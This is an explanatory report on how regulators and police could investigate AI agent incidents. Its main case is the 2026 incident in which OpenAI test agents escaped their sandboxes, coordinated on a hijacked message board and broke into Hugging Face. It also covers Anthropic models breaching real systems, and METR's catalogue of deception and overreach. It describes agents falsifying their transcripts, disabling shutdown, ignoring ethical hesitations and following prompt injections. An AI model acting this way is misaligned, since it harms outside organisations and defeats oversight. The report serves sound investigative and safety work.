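# Building the capacity of regulators and police to investigate AI agent incidents

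## What is an AI agent incident, and who investigates one?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little step-by-step direction from a person. An AI agent incident is an event in which an agent's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. Investigating an incident means establishing what the agent did, why, and who is responsible. The company that built the agent has usually done this, using its own records. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it became a pressing question who else should investigate such incidents and with what powers.

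### How an agent works

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot send an email or delete a file by itself. The code around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs any program the output calls for, and feeds the result back in. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

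Suppose a user asks OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, for a reminder on Friday to ring the dentist. The scaffold sends the model this message along with the agent's standing instructions and notes from earlier conversations. The model first writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, about which Friday and what hour to set. It then produces a tool call, which is a request to one program or service, to create a scheduled task. The scaffold runs the request and logs the outcome, and the model writes a short confirmation, which is often all the user sees. The transcript records the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results of the whole run. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines what OpenClaw leaves on disk. Each tool call has an identifier that is repeated in the matching result, so an examiner can pair a request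 with its effect.

Any of these parts can fail while the others work. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that leaves a bug in place because the scaffold did not pass all the error messages to the model.

### Incidents and hazards

The working definitions come from the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months, by the account in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

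- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- damage to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, and near misses count as hazards. The categories are broad, so health includes mental health, property includes an organisation's finances and reputation, and use includes misuse, whether deliberate or not.

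In practice, incidents and hazards can be hard to tell apart. The OECD runs a monitor that uses an AI classifier to sort news coverage. Its entry on the 2026 break-ins, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, is labeled a "hazard" on the ground that the coverage describes no actual harm. Yet the entry's summary describes agents hacking the systems of outside companies, which looks like harm to property. The OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views, but an agency whose duties begin only when there is an "incident" would have to make the same choice without many of the facts.

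### Four kinds of case

Nothing in the OECD definitions turns on fault. For an investigator it matters a good deal who meant what.

When a person uses an agent to do harm, the agent is an instrument and the case resembles other computer crime. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In one, a group with suspected backing from the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about 30 targets. In the other, a single attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

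An attacker may instead hijack someone else's agent. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will read it and the model treats the text as an instruction. In EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email with hidden instructions could lead the model to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it, so it is probably a hazard in OECD terms. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories omit the information that would show why the agent complied.

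An agent can also cause an incident by mistake. In one case, with no attacker involved, an agent with remote access to its user's computer altered the system until the machine no longer worked.

Finally, an agent may knowingly act against the wishes of its developer or user. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such behaviour, classes a bad action as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. "Knew" is shorthand here, since the essay leaves open whether models have anything like human motives. It treats motives as simple factors that help to explain what a model does across many situations.

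METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The catalogue lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, METR found both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly went beyond its task. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

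That count is a minimum, and it comes from a narrow set of sources. METR drew 18 cases from its own tests, choosing those that seemed most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that the company publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may well reflect how much it publishes rather than how badly its models behave. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. No regulator, police force or court supplied any of the cases, though public bodies can find such behaviour when they test for it. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions by agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models.

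### Why the kind is often unknown at first

Investigators do not know at the start what kind of incident they are dealing with. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an invented case in which a financial advice firm runs an assistant on another company's model. The assistant can consult a store of documents and execute transactions. For some weeks it nudges clients into buying a fraudulent product, and then it carries out a transaction that nobody authorised. The client who lost money cannot tell which of several possible causes was responsible. Someone may have poisoned the data used in the model's later training, corrupted an entry in the document store, or inserted an instruction by prompt injection. It is also possible that nobody attacked the system, and that a model update changed the assistant's behaviour or the check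 on transactions was too weak.

The victim of an outside intrusion has even less evidence to work with. Chocron and colleagues write that the affected service can see hostile traffic but not the account behind it, while the model's vendor has logs tied to accounts but no quick way to find the relevant session. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. The incident had looked like a crime by unknown people, but the agents responsible were acting against their developer's wishes.

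Even when investigators have identified the agent and obtained its transcript, they may still struggle to tell an error from a knowing violation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours for which closer study found a benign explanation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated web search results when testers gave it defamatory material about Anthropic. Anthropic traced this apparent deception to the model mistaking the material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. In another test, models disabled their shutdown mechanism, but stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing their maths problems.

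The list was compiled to make a point, so it can't be used to estimate how often the innocent explanation is correct. Some of the explanations are also less innocent than others. In the system card from which METR took 13 of its 44 cases, Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's overly aggressive methods to excessive zeal for completing the user's goals. Zeal is not obviously an excuse, since an agent can knowingly overstep to complete a task.

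The right remedy depends on why the model acted. If it deleted its monitoring code out of confusion, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval may be enough, but a model that was trying to escape monitoring would look for a way around the filter.

### Who investigates, and what each wants

Several investigators might take up the case of the financial assistant, each with a different aim.

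| Investigator | Aim | What it would ask about the financial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built or runs the agent | Repair | Which part failed, and does the fix hold? |
| The victim | Containment | Can the agent still reach the account, and where did the money go? |
| A safety regulator | Prevention and compliance | Do other firms have the same weakness, and did this one follow the rules? |
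| An attorney general or consumer authority | Breach of law | What did the firm tell its clients, and what did it know at the time? |
| Police and prosecutors | A crime and a culprit | Who planted the false data, and who profited? |
| An independent evaluator | Understanding | Why did the model behave this way, and would it do so elsewhere? |

Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have complete documentation of, and access to, their own systems, but poor incentives to publish some of what they find. An outside authority starts with the harmful outputs and whatever else it can persuade or oblige the developer to hand over.

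A proposal that METR published on July 28, 2026 gives the clearest picture of what an independent evaluator would want to learn. According to The Decoder, METR would ask which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether different copies of a model colluded. It would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. A victim that needs to get an agent out of its servers immediately cannot wait that long, which is one reason METR also sees a use for narrower first investigations.

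Insurers and legislators also have an interest in investigating incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, recommends that insurers encourage or provide a forensic examination as part of the claims process. After the Hugging Face break-in, Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee probe and sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions, according to midian182 in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Fortune (2026) called for a more permanent body, a regulator that can compel AI companies to cooperate and turn over evidence. It cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the scope of an air crash investigation.

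### Finding causes and assigning blame

Investigators may examine an incident to learn what caused it and what should change, or to establish blame by finding a person or company that broke a duty. Both kinds of inquiry use the same records, but they can reach quite different conclusions.

Ezell and colleagues borrow their account of causes from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. Suppose an agent reads a doctored web page and sends its user's private data to a stranger. One link in the chain is the system, because the scaffold did not screen incoming text. Another is the context, which includes the page itself and perhaps more access than the task required. The last is what they call a cognitive error, which here is the model's failure to tell a planted instruction from a real one. They use the term to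 classify failures and do not assume a human-like mind. Someone can fix a problem at each link. Whoever doctored the page may deserve most of the blame, but convicting that person would leave the scaffold as vulnerable as before.

There is no agreement on how far back an investigation should look for a root cause. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) defines it as the first point at which a run departed from correct execution, which suits an engineer who is debugging. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats aviation as the standard because its investigators look beyond the technical failure to maintenance schedules, training and communication. The wider sense is more useful for a public inquiry, where a root cause is the condition in training, design, deployment or management without which the incident would probably not have happened.

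Blame is also hard to assign when no person intended the harm. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, a human who did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. But serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, so a prosecutor who finds no human with one may have no one to charge, and it would still be unclear why the agents acted as they did.

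### How these cases differ from ordinary software failures

Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that digital investigators already deal with short-lived data, scattered evidence and the need to document who held it. Agents make the job harder, partly because their behaviour may not repeat. A conventional program will usually fail the same way again if it gets the same input in the same state. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave consistently even after fixing every variable they controlled. A request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled task and sometimes an edit to a file of chores that the agent checks periodically. Behaviour varies because the model's output is partly random, its input changes as the agent's notes accumulate, and outside services return different responses at different times. Configuration files, stored credentials and folder layouts did stay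 the same from run to run, which gives examiners something consistent to work from.

The evidence is also held by many parties. The provider has records of the model calls, the operator has the scaffold and the tools, and the victim has the traffic. A web page that diverted the agent may change or disappear before anyone saves it. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers create the same difficulty, and that existing methods are good enough for individual incidents. They worry about volume, because every case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents can generate incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

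The volume of text is another difficulty. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators who later examined the agents' behaviour received about 1,300 transcripts. A small team cannot read all of that closely, so the obvious solution is to give the logs to another language model. But as logs grow larger and more scattered, language models tend to settle on a plausible-looking failure before they have searched the rest of the evidence, according to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*.

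## What did the first outside investigations of agent incidents achieve?

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies and a small team of outside researchers investigated. Hugging Face could see what the intruder did on its servers but could not identify it. OpenAI had the transcripts and logs that identified its own agents, but did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI later invited the outside researchers, who looked mainly at how the agents behaved and why.

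### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the fullest chronology. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They ran in sandboxes, environments meant to be cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the test would measure everything the models could do.

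| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | An agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a file, on an internal server that supplies software packages. The next day, other agents began to find such notes |
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using these notes, and some internet access that the rules did not allow |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
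| July 5 | After the package server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the public internet and started a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, until Hugging Face cut off their access |
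| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert revealed unexpected agent activity inside OpenAI's research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face incident, and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI told the public |

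OpenAI had several chances to investigate further before the break-in. By the end of June its responders knew agents were using the package server as a message board. A week later they knew agents had taken over the server. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed within two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

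Hugging Face did most of what a victim can do. It cut off the intruder, replaced stolen passwords and digital keys, reconstructed the roughly 17,600 automated actions and contacted the FBI.

The two investigations connected almost by accident. The July 19 alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. During the clean-up, responders preserved files from an outside storage account the agents had been using and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had also come across the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

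So Hugging Face had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI's report does not include when Hugging Face found the clue or how it interpreted it. If the agents had shown no activity after July 13, OpenAI might not have looked again for some time. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems and 23 days after the June alert. An agency with the power to demand records from both companies could have matched them sooner, but only if it had a reason to approach OpenAI.

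### What each inquiry could see

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI, with CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | The victim company | Staff from across the developer, outside lawyers and retained experts | Three outside researchers |
| Time | Public notice three days after it cut the agents off | About five weeks from the July 19 alert to its report | Six days on site, in three visits |
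| Data | Traces on its own systems, including about 17,600 actions | Its own infrastructure, logs, preserved files and models | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and interviews |
| Scope | The intrusion into its systems | The attack, earlier warnings, its response and its remedies | Seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour |
| Main result | Reconstructed and contained the intrusion, without learning whose agents were responsible | The route of the attack, the models involved and the warnings it missed | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and what they wanted |

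Only OpenAI could answer some questions. It established that its agents had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production systems, and had downloaded four private code repositories. It also found that the agents had used exposed credentials belonging to customers of other services. Without OpenAI's account, outsiders would know very little about the missed warnings of May and June.

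OpenAI was still investigating itself. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had retained it to assist the company's outside lawyers. Such expert checking may well make a report more accurate, but it doesn't give the public a second account to compare with the company's.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, the day after METR published its general proposal for such inquiries. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

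As Greenblatt and his colleagues set them out, the agreed questions were:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
- What were the key actions, and in what order did they happen?
- How did the agents reason, and how did this change during the incident?
- Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
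- Did different copies of a model collaborate significantly, and how?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions from METR's own proposal. OpenAI asked for the last one.

The team started its visit with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and some 150,000 entries from the message board. It asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, then the full set of 1.2 million board entries late on the final day. Most of the entries were fragments of files, so the number of complete messages and files is much smaller. In its first draft, the team wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 it sent OpenAI a list of the data it would need to be sure it had seen everything relevant, and offered to go ahead without that data if its report explained the gap. OpenAI preferred to go ahead because assembling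 the data would take substantial extra time.

On a second visit, on August 5 and 6, the team measured the gap. It drew 100 messages from the board at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. It found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a much larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. The company then invited the team back for August 15 and 16 and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. This time OpenAI had chosen them with a simple search for any agent whose transcript mentioned the message board. The team drew another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found the probable author of six more.

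Other investigators could copy this check. A company's selection of transcripts may look complete to someone who has nothing to compare it with. Here the message board was a second record of the same events, and comparing the two revealed the gap. The team still had to take some things on trust, since OpenAI supplied both records and the agents might in principle have altered either. The team thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board.

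The extra visits changed both the findings and the team's confidence in them. The researchers learned only during the third one that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the inquiry had ended on July 31 as planned, its report would have been based on a minority of the evidence and would have omitted the falsification.

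Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, so the three researchers delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and spot-checked what they could. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The researchers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days. Between their first visit and their last, OpenAI raised the researchers' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

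The team found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the message board, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

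The outside inquiry added detail to OpenAI's account of why agents went to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's chronology, they inferred that it might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Greenblatt and his colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. About 60 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, while roughly 30 seemed to be looking mainly for solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. These numbers are rough, because AI analysts did the sorting and the team had no time to check it carefully. The distinction still matters for prevention, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little to discourage an agent that is trying to find out how its grader works.

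The test was partly to blame. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the task requires, which they did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the package server and to each other. One OpenAI researcher also told the team that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. That might help explain why they followed each other's requests so readily, but the team could not pursue it under the terms of the inquiry.

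### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI limited the period under investigation to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The parties agreed that every question beyond the seven was out of scope, including how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were. METR had also proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour, but none of these questions was included.

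Within that scope, the team could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. It spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI said that, after the incident, it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, so not even its own researchers could use it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant that the team could not test its explanations by running the model again.

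OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The researchers secured the right to give a general description of the scope and terms of their work. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

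Critics argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent. OpenAI chose the dates, could veto questions and edit the result, and will decide whether to invite the same people again. They said the company got credit for openness while shielding its most embarrassing decisions from scrutiny, and that the researchers might have done better to withdraw publicly than to accept these terms.

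Greenblatt and his colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They were aware that their report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders after a serious incident, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and sharing much more data than it had at first, and they regard the exercise as a strong precedent.

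The criticism seems strongest on scope, because no outsider examined why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27 or why the tests resumed on July 7. The public knows about those decisions because OpenAI chose to disclose them, and has only OpenAI's explanation of them. There is little sign, however, that OpenAI suppressed unwelcome answers to the seven questions. The report is blunt about what the agents knew and did, and OpenAI helped to show how incomplete its first selection of transcripts had been.

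Legislators had to rely on much the same evidence. Senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive declined to appear. METR's president attended and gave written evidence on the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

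### Anthropic's search of its past tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic published its first results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 past test runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

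The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months, and finding it took two days once someone looked. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

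In every test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. Anthropic therefore judged in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By its account, the models broke into real systems largely because they believed the systems were part of the exercise.

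Both the count and the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident in January 2026. METR's inquiry therefore helped to uncover an incident before the inquiry had properly begun. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from training and testing. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

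Anthropic published its revised diagnosis in September. It said its models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It based this partly on replays, in which it restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Yet when Anthropic made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. It also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single root cause.

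The correction went against the company's own interest, which makes it more credible. It also shows the risk for authorities that have to act quickly. A regulator that had accepted the July report and closed the case would have recorded three incidents caused mainly by a badly configured test, and would have missed the fourth incident and the evidence that the models' behavior was partly to blame.

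A cause can also lie outside the company that is investigating. Irregular built the tests in all four incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. This reading is compatible with Anthropic's, since a bad configuration can give a reckless model the opportunity to misbehave. The outlet had earlier reported on three breaches at three AI labs that involved one vendor. But a developer that searches only its own transcripts will not find what happened to the vendor's other clients.

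METR's inquiry at Anthropic had better terms than the one at OpenAI. According to Anthropic, the agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks, which the two could extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. In July, Anthropic had also talked about letting METR run the relevant models. The inquiry was still under way when Anthropic published its September assessment, and METR was due to examine all four incidents.

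Even an investigator with wide access may be restricted in what it can publish, and these restrictions varied in METR's other work at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR published it. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a subject unrelated to the incidents. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

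## What records must exist before an incident can be investigated?

The inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic depended on transcripts that the companies had kept of their own tests. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the record of a test more than six months old. When an agent works for a customer instead, the company that supplies the model may delete its records within 30 days or never store them, and investigators then cannot obtain them, whatever their legal powers.

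### Matching records to causes

Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which records would confirm or rule out each one. The causes are system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, the same three groups as in the example of the doctored web page.

System factors are features of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include the data and human feedback used in training, the learning methods, the scaffold, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. One fault in these can cause a whole class of incidents. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users excessively. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Without a record of those changes, an outsider would have had little to test. Other causes are simpler.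 A month later, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the system prompt.

Contextual factors vary from one use to the next. They include how the user worded the task, the tools the agent had, and the information it found. For example, a customer service agent may normally look up a client's orders before giving advice, but give generic advice when the order database refuses further requests. The model is working properly in this case, and an investigator would need the log of the refused request to see that.

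Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors by the stage at which the agent went wrong, using the example of an agent that adds payments to a website:

- Observation: it overlooks code that already does part of the job.
- Understanding: it does not grasp what a subscription is, so it never bills returning customers.
- Decision: it builds its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists.
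- Action: it writes the right code but leaves out the handling of errors.

Three kinds of information help investigators tell these causes apart. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold. System documentation and access cover the system's design, its change history, and the means to run it again. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what state it was in.

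| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's prompts, and web pages or other outside text | | Yes | |
| Logs of the scaffold's parts | Yes | | |
| Model's reasoning, responses and actions, with times and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation, change logs and code | Yes | | |
| Exact version and settings, and access to the model (mainly for replay) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
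| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |

The division is a little too neat, because investigators can't tell that an agent misread a request unless they have the request. But it shows how much an investigation depends on the model's own output. If nobody kept the agent's reasoning and actions, investigators can look for cognitive errors only by running the model again. Even if the reasoning was kept, they still have to decide how far to trust it.

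Tool information is the easiest type of record to forget. An agent that shops online leaves a log of its requests, but an investigator may also need to know what was in the basket before the agent started and whose credentials it used. Some agents work through a browser and log only screenshots, which may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

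Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report should by default name the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include logs with the sensitive parts removed. The company would keep the complete logs private but hand them over if investigators asked.

### What the public record of EchoLeak leaves open

Some analysis is possible without these records. Ezell and colleagues analyzed EchoLeak, the email flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, using only public information.

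On the system side, they could conclude that the scaffold neither caught the malicious input nor stopped confidential data from going to an untrusted outsider, but they could not say why, because Microsoft has not published the scaffold's design. On context, they knew that an attacker could place a request in an inbox that Copilot read, but they had little information about which emails would work. They could not identify the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden command from a request by its user, or it may have recognised the command as malicious and complied anyway.

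Those two possibilities need different fixes. If the model failed to identify where the instruction came from, Microsoft might mark outside text more clearly. Clearer marking would do little if the model identified the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway.

The missing activity logs would show the email as Copilot received it, the prompts the scaffold built from it, and the output. The model's reasoning, also missing, might show how it ranked the hidden instructions against the user's. The missing documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences would show what the patch altered, and therefore whether Microsoft had blocked one kind of email or fixed the underlying weakness.

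Public incident databases have the same limitation because they rely on news coverage and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A database without these details could record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

### Which evidence disappears first

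Digital investigators conventionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a computer's memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems.

| | Evidence | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | Usually instruments installed beforehand, since new work may overwrite it within a single request |
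| 2 | The context window: all the text put before the model | Someone logging or intercepting it at the time |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | A capture system that is already running |
| 4 | Ordinary memory of the computer running the agent | Conventional memory forensics, which does not yet handle AI software well |
| 5 | Logs of requests and responses | Whether the operator switched logging on |
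| 6 | The store of documents that the agent searches | A copy made before people add or remove documents |
| 7 | Saved records of the agent's actions, and its memory | Whether the scaffold keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights, the numbers that training produces | Cooperation from whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model's development | Cooperation from the original developer |

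They advise investigators to start with the most volatile evidence they can reach, even if more durable evidence would prove more, because a document store may change within hours while the model's weights will probably still exist next week.

The first three layers usually survive only if someone arranged to record them before the incident. The last two are stable and often provide the best evidence of the cause, especially if somebody tampered with the training data. But the developer usually holds them, so they are likely to be the hardest for an injured party to get. Different levels of access to the model can make this evidence easier to get, but they cannot recover a context window that nobody saved.

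Even the stable layers of the record can mislead investigators. In the invented financial assistant case, the regulator preserves the transcripts and the version number it was given, then learns that the provider has since updated the model. It can test the new version, but it can't show that the old one would have behaved the same way. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the exact version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. They describe it as missing from current practice.

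Nobody has yet evaluated the scheme on a body of real investigations, and its authors call it a first scaffold. It ranks evidence largely by how fast the technology destroys it, but for logs, the company's deletion policy often matters more. A company may keep a transcript intact for 30 days and then delete it, so an investigator needs the retention schedule as much as the ranking.

### How long companies keep their records

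AI companies usually keep records for up to 30 days when customers use a model through its API, the interface that lets their own software call it. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it needs them to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic could keep them for up to two years after detecting a violation.

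How long records are kept also depends on the product. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default of six years for transcripts of organisations' sessions on users' own machines, in applications such as Claude Code. Some remote sessions have no default period. So if two agents using the same model did the same damage, one agent's record might be kept years longer than the other's.

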